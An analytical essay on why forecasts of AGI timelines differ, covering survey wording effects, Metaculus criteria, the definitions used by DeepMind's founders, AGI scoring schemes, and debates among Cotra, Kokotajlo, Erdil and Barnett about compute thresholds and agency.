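Suppose forecaster A is certain of 13.3 months and forecaster B is certain of 79.7. Pooling their forecasts with equal weight gives a 50% chance of each date. The pooled forecast would be exactly the same if A and B each gave even odds to the two dates, though they would then agree completely and both be very uncertain. Distinguishing these cases requires each person's full probability distribution. A standard formula, the law of total variance, can then separate the spread within people from the spread between them.

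Resolving a disagreement may therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place. If economists each think growth could be anything from 1% to 6%, and their central guesses run from 2% to 3%, persuading them all to adopt the same central guess would barely narrow the range a government has to plan for. Two people whose ranges overlap may still disagree in a way that matters if one gives an outcome a 2% chance and the other gives it 30%.

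### Superforecasters, cruxes and joint studies

Much of the research on these disputes compares specialists in AI with superforecasters, generalists who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues note that the term comes from research on geopolitical questions. A superforecaster's record is a reason to take their judgement seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be accurate about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results are evidence about C, but they leave open who has the better view of f, where knowledge of how institutions absorb new technology might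 matter more.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view on the main dispute. "Will the time horizon exceed 100 hours within a year?" is a crux for A and B. If the answer is yes and B adopts the 4-month doubling, B's date falls to 39.9 months and the gap shrinks by 60%. If the answer is no and A adopts the 8-month doubling, A's date rises only to 26.6 months and the gap shrinks by 20%. One answer can therefore close three times as much of the gap as the other, so a fair measure of a crux has to account for how likely each answer is.

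In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study under rules that both sides accept. They agree on the wording of the questions and what will count as evidence before they see the results, so whoever turns out to be wrong cannot easily dispute either afterwards. Nobody has to change their mind at the end, but the two sides will almost certainly notice if they define a term differently, because they have to agree on how to measure it.

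### When capability is not a single number

The model treats capability as a single quantity that rises until it reaches a threshold. Some AI researchers object that no such quantity exists. AI is far better at some things than at others, and as Sarma and colleagues present the objection, a system might write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning. If abilities stay that uneven, there is no single dimension to track and no agreed way to combine the separate abilities into one measure, so the question "When will AGI arrive?" would have no clear answer.

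Among current models, which one passes a threshold depends on what is measured. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record, but in software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If the threshold is 165, only Astra passes on the overall index and only Fable 5.1 passes on the software index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

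Uneven abilities rule out some definitions of AGI but not all of them. Sarma and colleagues observe that if AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition stays coherent however uneven a system's abilities are. In the model, C becomes a list of abilities, each with its own expert level, and the event occurs when the last of them reaches that level, so a forecast of AGI is a forecast about that last ability. Forecasters still have to list the tasks and define expert level for each, which is hard, but any operationalisation requires work of that kind.

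This answers the charge of incoherence but leaves a practical problem. As Sarma and colleagues concede, a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains. If the slowest ability needs two more doublings at 4 months each, the wait is 8 months. If it needs twenty, the wait is 80 months, though the score is 80% in both cases. A milestone that requires every ability may also come too late to be much use for planning. Stein-Perlman makes this complaint about definitions that require machines to beat workers at every task, and dangerous skills in hacking or biology could well arrive before any version of AGI does. A forecaster who cares about one of those dangers does better to name the abilities it depends on and forecast them directly.

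## Surveys and forecasting questions where the wording changes the date

In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 AI researchers predicted when machines would outperform people at everything, in the largest survey of the field up to that time. Everyone contacted had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 15% of them took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

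Some of the forecasts have already proved wrong. The researchers thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped produce in November 2026, though human researchers supplied the initial strategies. That error was about the rate of progress, since mathematicians agree on what a proof is. The survey's dates for human-level AI are harder to interpret, because Grace and colleagues asked about nearly the same event in two ways and got answers 69 years apart.

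### Every task and every occupation

Some respondents got a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others got a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are automatable. An occupation counts as automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Under both definitions, respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

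Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the question about tasks, and in 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), the question about occupations. The curves are much closer together at 10%, which they reach in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

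By these definitions, FAOL should not come later than HLMI. A job consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do the same for every job. If anything, FAOL should come first, since people do some tasks that belong to no job. Yet FAOL has the later date in every published wave of the survey. In 2022 the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the date for HLMI was 2061, while FAOL was 122 years away.

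### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also asked for answers in two forms. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50 years, for FAOL). The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Both groups were random and read the same definition, so rate, threshold and definition can't explain the difference. People seem so unsure of these dates that changing the form of the question can double their estimate of the wait.

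Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the individual answers. These are the medians:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 70 years | 2% |

The answers about tasks are inconsistent, because if the chance reaches 50% in 20 years, the chance given for 20 years should also be 50%. But occupations come out much later than tasks in both columns, so the form of the answer did not cause that gap.

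The wording also mattered more than some differences between the respondents. Those who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, compared with a gap of 17 years between the two forms of the question and 69 years between tasks and occupations. Individual researchers did differ widely, with the middle 70% of answers for an even chance of HLMI ranging from 7 to 50 years, but only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

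### Why the two dates are so far apart

Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have held the same beliefs about how fast AI was improving. This mostly rules out the rate of progress as an explanation for the gap. People who expected a war or a collapse could still have given later dates for occupations, because only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But the FAOL group also forecast four single occupations without that assumption, and Adamczewski's figures suggest that expecting a collapse explains little of the gap. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073 was 90%, compared with 10% for all occupations.

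The definition could explain the gap if respondents read more into the questions than was written there. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability.

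A threshold explanation is harder to defend, because random assignment should also have evened out beliefs about how capable AI must be. But the questions may have changed those beliefs. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a very hard case in mind. (The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs, the respondents' own field.) The HLMI group also had to allow for the hardest task, but nothing prompted them to think of one. If that accounts for the gap, the same person would give different dates for one event depending on what they had just been thinking about, and the gap would reflect incoherence rather than disagreement between respondents.

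Incoherent answers probably explain much of the gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), since changing the form of the question moved the date substantially even for HLMI alone. We can't tell from the survey how much they explain, because each person answered only one of the two questions. A better test would ask the same people both questions, point out that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, and let them revise their answers. Those who then moved their dates together would have been incoherent at first, while anyone who kept them decades apart would have to explain what an occupation includes besides its tasks.

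Adamczewski treats the two questions as one and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives an even chance by 2073. One reason for pooling is that people quote the survey selectively. Of seven papers that cited either date, six gave only the one for tasks. Pooling prevents that, but it is unclear what 2073 refers to. If the two events are the same, it is a compromise between inconsistent answers, and if they are different, it is the date of neither. The single date also hides a split among the researchers. When asked whether machines would be able to do all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many were nearly certain they would and many others were nearly certain they would not. Adamczewski would rather people quote a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

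### Newer surveys

The researcher survey ran again in 2024, but Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* still listed the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent forecast, from a survey in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

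This threshold is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, because it excludes physical work, requires only nine-tenths of the tasks and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. The median expert still gave 2050, three years later than the HLMI date from 2023, though AI had improved a great deal in between. The two surveys asked different people in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that most of its own panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asked for the year, assuming that they would.

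The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Assuming agreement, the experts' 75% date was 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 60%. Interpolating between these gives a 50% overall chance by around 2057, though this is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. A footnote in the article defines the event as AI beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a profession is harder than beating the 90th percentile, and a reader can't tell how many panellists had the harder version in mind.

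A different group of respondents can give a much earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median HLMI date of 2030 among participants in the previous year's forecasting exercise. HLMI was also defined differently, as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no mention of physical work or cost. The 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 therefore combines the effects of a different definition and different respondents, which can't be separated using the two dates alone.

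### The two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, avoids some of this ambiguity by writing a long test for each event. One of its questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and another asks about the first "general" AI system. In each case a single system has to pass every part of the test:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
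|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a hard set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
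| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam from images of its pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

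In July 2026 the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Each question had about 1,800 forecasters, and many presumably answered both, so most of the three-year gap probably comes from the different tests used to define the two kinds of AI.

The model car is the most likely reason for the later date. AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to fail exam questions or programming interviews, but assembling the car requires a robot with good hands, controlled by the same system that passes the written tests. The long conversation may also make the date later, because judges can catch a machine for being too quick or too knowledgeable as well as for being stupid. This is an inference from what the tests require, since the forecasts aren't broken down by criterion.

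Forecasters were still waiting for weakly general AI in 2026, perhaps because some of the question's conditions have little to do with general ability. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, but a model trained on most of the public internet has almost certainly seen more. Someone also has to organise the Turing test and announce the result, so a forecast on this question is partly a forecast of whether anyone will do that.

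Changes of mind are easier to see when a question's criteria stay fixed. In February 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. A year later it was April 2033, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, and by July 2026 it was back to November 2030. Since the definition hadn't changed, either forecasters had changed their views about progress or the difficulty of the tests, or different people were forecasting. The swings are about as large as the gap between the two questions, so comparing their dates from different months would mean little. The date for weakly general AI moved by more than nine months between Metaculus snapshots from June and July 2026.

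Even with the same criteria, the reported date depends on how a site summarises its forecasts. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market that copies the Metaculus criteria, has shown an expected date, or mean, of 2036. A few very late forecasts raise a mean much more than a median, so part of the difference from 2030 may come from using a mean.

### Hassabis's AGI and Legg's minimal AGI

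Company leaders rarely write tests like these. Two founders of Google DeepMind have each given a date, and the dates are hard to compare. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or in 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity.

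In an interview covered by The Decoder (*Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*), Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Legg expected "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

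Which of the two founders expects faster progress depends on which of Legg's events matches Hassabis's. Legg's date is a little earlier if Hassabis means something like minimal AGI, but later if he means full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, Legg's interval puts full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year after the latest date Hassabis gave. The Einstein Test suggests that Hassabis means full AGI, since inventing general relativity is beyond what people can typically do. So if the two founders disagree at all, Hassabis probably expects faster progress.

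That conclusion is tentative. Legg's figures come from a single interview and may be out of date. Hassabis gave a range of dates without a probability, and "expects" could mean a chance of 55% or 90%. Legg gave minimal AGI an even chance by 2028, but that doesn't mean he would give the same chance to a system that could pass the Einstein Test. Someone could compare the two founders properly by asking Legg for a date for the Einstein Test and Hassabis for a date for minimal AGI.

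Other people in the industry think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Without one, nobody can tell whether they disagree with Hassabis about what AI can do or only about what "AGI" means.

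### Scoring AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to settle what the term means by scoring AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% signifies AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper divides each ability into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding other minds, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. Graders set tasks for each ability and judge whether the system can do them. Because there is no fixed set of questions, companies can't simply train on the answers, but two graders may give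 different scores.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

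The total score rose 30 points in about two years, and at that pace the remaining 43 points would take about three more. But speed and the two kinds of long-term memory, which account for 23 of the missing points, did not improve between the two models. A forecast based on the total would assume that gains in mathematics and hearing help predict when memory will improve.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that stores no new memories loses only 10 points, although it is doubtful that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They describe a system that scores 90% but cannot store memories as functionally impaired by "amnesia", call their weights one of many possible choices, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

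The more general objection is that any weighting builds in a threshold when the pass mark is below 100%. At 100% the weights make no difference, because a system needs full marks in every ability. But suppose people start to treat 90% as close enough. With equal weights, a system with no memory storage and full marks elsewhere passes. If memory storage is worth 20 points and the other nine abilities share the remaining 80, the same system scores 80% and fails, so the weights determine whether AGI requires memory storage. They also affect how far away AGI appears to be. GPT-5's 57% becomes 51% if memory storage is worth 20 points and 63% if it doesn't count.

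Because the definition requires 100%, the threshold depends on which abilities it includes and the standard for each task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, separates Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which predates the dispute about AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. It identifies one advantage of the ten abilities, which is that the theory fixes them in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a system fails. But the definition doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough.

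Test conditions can affect a model's score as much as its weights do. AGI Society gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. If the pass mark were 90%, the model would pass only with the second.

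A perfect score would be a different event from those in the researcher survey. Hendrycks and colleagues test for the mental abilities of an educated adult, but not for physical work or specialised professional skills. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which is much closer to both HLMI and FAOL. A forecaster could expect a score of 100% in 2030 and full automation of labor in 2060 without contradiction.

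## Forecasters who shared a definition and still disagreed

In November 2023, three experienced forecasters agreed to predict when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Their dates spanned 36 years. The forecasters were Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch. Habryka published their three-hour written debate as *AI Timelines*.

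| | Median wait | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

This wording excludes physical work and the time employers take to adopt AI, but it is still ambiguous because it doesn't mention cost or specify who would judge the result. Cotra has since written on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median. But Erdil expects a wait ten times as long as Kokotajlo does, so this ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

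### How much compute is enough

Kokotajlo and Cotra reasoned from the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power (compute) developers need to train a sufficiently capable AI and when they will have that much. The model treats better algorithms as reducing the compute needed. Forecasters who use it can disagree about rates, meaning how fast compute grows and algorithms improve, or about the threshold, meaning how much compute would be enough with today's algorithms.

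The three forecasters largely agreed on the recent rate of progress. Erdil estimated that better algorithms had been equivalent to about one doubling of compute a year, and the other two endorsed this, though Kokotajlo also credited algorithms with roughly half of all progress. They also mostly agreed that companies could scale up quickly for a few years just by spending more, but would then need new chip factories and data centres, and growth would slow.

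But Kokotajlo's threshold was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He no longer put much weight on comparisons with the human brain, and he thought that a lot of training on short tasks and a little on long ones would be enough. Cotra had come to accept both points, but she thought AI was still poor at learning new things from a few examples and at coping with strange or hostile inputs. She thought both weaknesses could be overcome, but only with bigger models or more tedious engineering.

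The expected slowdown in compute makes a difference like this matter more. Suppose, with invented figures, that two forecasters both expect compute to grow tenfold a year for three years and then tenfold every four years. If one thinks AI needs 100 times today's compute and the other thinks it needs 10,000 times, the first expects to wait two years and the second seven, because the last factor of ten comes after the slowdown. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would reach the agreed level before the fast growth ended, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. As Cotra remarked, a single piece of evidence could account for the difference between 25% and 50%, and it is hard to argue about which of them has misjudged it.

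Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about the future rate of progress. Kokotajlo expected AI that could do the work of a remote engineer to speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold. Cotra expected the same speedup, but only after laboratories had spent some time integrating the systems into their work. Kokotajlo could easily imagine the event in 2025 and doubled the wait to allow for setbacks, which gave 2027, but he thought it very implausible that he should add another 15 years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to adjust a trend line. Cotra thought his timetable left too little room for things to go wrong. In Habryka's summary, product delays and the slowdown in compute probably explain some of the gap between their forecasts, but not most of it.

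### Erdil's doubts about the model

Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a compute-based model had captured most of what mattered. If he were sure of this, he would more or less agree with Cotra.

That one doubt could explain the whole gap between 13 and 40 years. Cotra gave about a 15% chance to a world as slow as Erdil's median or slower, so if the model is right, the chance of the event within 40 years is about 85%. Erdil's overall chance would then be 50% if the event had only about a 15% chance when the model is wrong. This calculation is rough, because Cotra's 15% referred to a whole scenario and not just a date. Erdil saw no other clear path to such an AI if scaling failed, and gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

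Erdil's main candidate for an ability that scaling might not provide was transfer, which means applying learning to something very different. Cotra's example was that humans evolved to hunt antelope and can run companies with the same brains. She and Erdil both doubted that AI would gain this ability within a few years, but they disagreed about whether it was a threshold AI had to reach before it could speed up research or the economy very much. Erdil thought it was. Cotra thought that developers could do without transfer by training AI directly on AI research, and she compared the result to a grizzly bear with an instinct for catching salmon.

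Kokotajlo disagreed with Erdil about both the rate of progress and the capability threshold. Erdil expected that even the AI of 2030 might lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complicated code and have poor judgment about which research to pursue. Kokotajlo replied that AI had all these faults in 2023, that they would shrink rapidly within a few years, and that they weren't serious obstacles anyway.

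### Six stages to superintelligence

Near the end of the debate, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in late 2026 after five earlier stages. For each stage, each debater then said how likely AGI by 2027 would be once that stage had happened.

| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
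| 2. A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a coworker, and researchers at AI laboratories are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all of a laboratory's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

These answers are easier to compare as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. From the start to stage 4, the odds rise by a factor of 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and 7 for Erdil. So all three would change their minds by about the same amount over four stages of progress, and they differed mainly in where they started. From stage 4 to stage 5, the odds roughly double for Kokotajlo and Cotra but rise 44-fold for Erdil. Erdil took stage 5 to mean that AI could do basically all the work of running a laboratory, and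 he couldn't imagine that without AGI. If AI did only the research, he would be far below 95% and might not change his mind at all. Kokotajlo had left AGI undefined in this exercise, so part of Erdil's jump depends on what the term means.

In a later comment under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months behind the scenario. By their 2023 answers, Kokotajlo would then be at 90% and Erdil at 30%. They would be further apart in percentage points than when they started, although both had moved towards AGI by 2027. (The delay also leaves less time before the deadline, which should lower everyone's figure.)

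### The evidence they asked for

Erdil said that a demonstration of transfer would change his forecast substantially. For example, developers might train an AI to learn unfamiliar video games, then give it a type of game it had never seen, such as a first-person shooter, and find that it played decently after about an hour. Erdil's forecast would then be closer to Cotra's, and Cotra's closer to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo didn't think AI needed that kind of transfer, so it wasn't a crux for him.

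By late 2026 AI had come close to this test. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out the rules of each environment for itself. But those environments are much smaller than a commercial video game, and the model did far worse with the standard software. In January 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she was still fairly sure AI couldn't play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training, but she gave about an 80% chance that it would by the end of the year.

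Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed on a more practical test over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He expected that within four years AI assistants would be able to build and run most of these experiments in place of human engineers. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

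The four years end in late 2027 at the earliest, and Kokotajlo is well ahead. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports similar results for software that is easy to check. Experiments can be harder to check than a compiler, so these results don't quite settle the question. The test can also be judged only by Kokotajlo's own experience.

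AI had not replaced 99% of remote jobs by late 2026. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The newer models that Epoch tried on its own work also fell short of what it expects of an employee. Success on separate tasks is much higher. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found that AI completed over 70% of text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, up from roughly 60% in spring 2024. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at a quality just good enough. Even that wouldn't meet the 2023 definition, because a job consists of many tasks and a worker has to connect them.

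### Erdil and Barnett on agency

In March 2025, in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil debated Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI with some of the shortest timelines there. They both estimated when economic growth would first exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. US growth was then about 2% to 2.5%. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

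Barnett made separate forecasts for AI capable of causing economic growth of 30% a year and for the growth itself. He expected the AI in 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner. But he was only 70% to 80% sure that it would cause growth that fast, so his median for the growth was 20 years or slightly more.

Both men expected AI to transform the economy, with most of the gains coming from AI doing ordinary work everywhere. They thought that people exaggerated what a data centre full of brilliant AI scientists could achieve. They also agreed about what AI was bad at. Claude had needed around 72 hours to get out of a cave in Pokémon, and Barnett had watched an AI agent get stuck in loops on simple web pages, even though AI had gone from hopeless to excellent at mathematics and competitive programming in about five years.

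Erdil took this unevenness to mean that AI lacked agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when something unexpected happens. In one of his examples, a single file in a numbered list contains a password. The AI is told that if any file is empty, all the files before it are empty too, and that opening a file costs a dollar. The password must be in the last file, but even models trained to reason opened files at random. Erdil saw no trend in this kind of ability that was clear enough to extrapolate.

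He also expected agency to be hard for a reason that builds on an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If nearly everyone is competent at something, evolution has probably optimised it, and engineers will struggle to match it. People differ enormously at chess, and programs needed about 100,000 times more compute to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. Almost everyone can plan an errand or assemble furniture, so those abilities may be much harder to reproduce than they seem. Barnett, who contributed the furniture example, accepted the argument.

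Barnett still thought the gap would close. AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. At that pace, if only three or four such domains were left, AI would master the last of them in 10 to 15 years. Whenever someone published a test that AI failed, models seemed to pass it soon afterwards. In about a year, they had gone from doing little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to beating human experts.

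Erdil answered that the same three successes had taken nine orders of magnitude of growth in compute, and that a little over three more orders of magnitude were likely by 2030. At three orders of magnitude per domain, that is enough for about one more domain. Barnett called this a very good point. Because both men expected growth in compute to slow down, counting domains against compute gives a later date than counting them against time.

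Erdil also doubted that only three or four domains were left. People had once thought that AI would transform the economy when it could answer common-sense questions about moving objects around, but models got better at those and the transformation didn't come. After each success, people found another missing ability that nobody had paid much attention to. Barnett replied, and Erdil agreed, that AI might need all the abilities together before it had a large effect, so a small effect so far didn't show that many were missing.

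Most of this disagreement is therefore about the threshold, in particular how many abilities AI still lacks and how hard they are. Some of it is about the rate at which AI will acquire them. Barnett expected models to solve puzzles like the one with the password within a few years, while Erdil thought it would take longer. The disagreement may also be about data. Erdil thought there was a more than 80% chance that about a trillion words of examples of AI making and following plans could fix the problem, but nobody had those examples or knew what they would cost to produce.

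Erdil said that a clear, rapid trend on a trustworthy test of agency would convince him, as would sudden progress at Pokémon, especially at versions with no published walkthrough. Barnett was less specific, but he hesitated because people had long predicted that AI would learn to stay coherent over long tasks, and it still hadn't.

Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR estimated a time horizon on software tasks of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January 2026 Cotra had forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, and within weeks she raised that to over 100 hours.

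Erdil's distinction has held up better outside software. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the reasoning models of 2025 were much better at mathematics and code but couldn't reliably book a flight, although many people thought this was changing by January 2026. A later episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, still lists AI's struggles to run a business. Erdil had already argued that automating mathematics would do little for the economy, so AI's successes in mathematics are weaker evidence against him than they look. On balance, Barnett was right to expect fast progress on long tasks, but it is unclear how much ordinary work that progress will cover.

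### How their dates have moved

Cotra has shortened her timeline by the largest proportion. In early 2025 she wrote in a comment on the 2023 debate that her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI had improved at tasks that take a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. She had also expected AI assistants that could shop and book restaurants by then, but they hadn't appeared. She said that if they had, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo gave their absence almost no weight because he hadn't expected useful assistants until a year or two before superintelligence.

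By October 2025, Cotra expected AI to beat top human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to a summary of her podcast interview about AI companies' safety plans. That is a harder test than the one from 2023, but her date is several years earlier. In 2026 she gave AI a 10% chance of fully automating AI research by the end of the year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

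In early 2025 Erdil cut his forecast from 40 years to 30, which moved the date from 2063 to 2055. In 2023 he had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and it took less than two. He had also expected individual laboratories to reach about $30 billion a year in revenue after ten years. By December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.5 billion, according to figures Cotra cites. Erdil considered revenue the more informative surprise. He didn't cut his forecast further because coherence and agency had improved only about as fast as he expected. In April 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast gave his timelines as "2045+", which is compatible with 2055 and so may not be another revision.

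Barnett doesn't seem to have published a new median since March 2025, when he gave 10 to 15 years, so we can't tell from his debate with Erdil whether their forecasts have converged since then.

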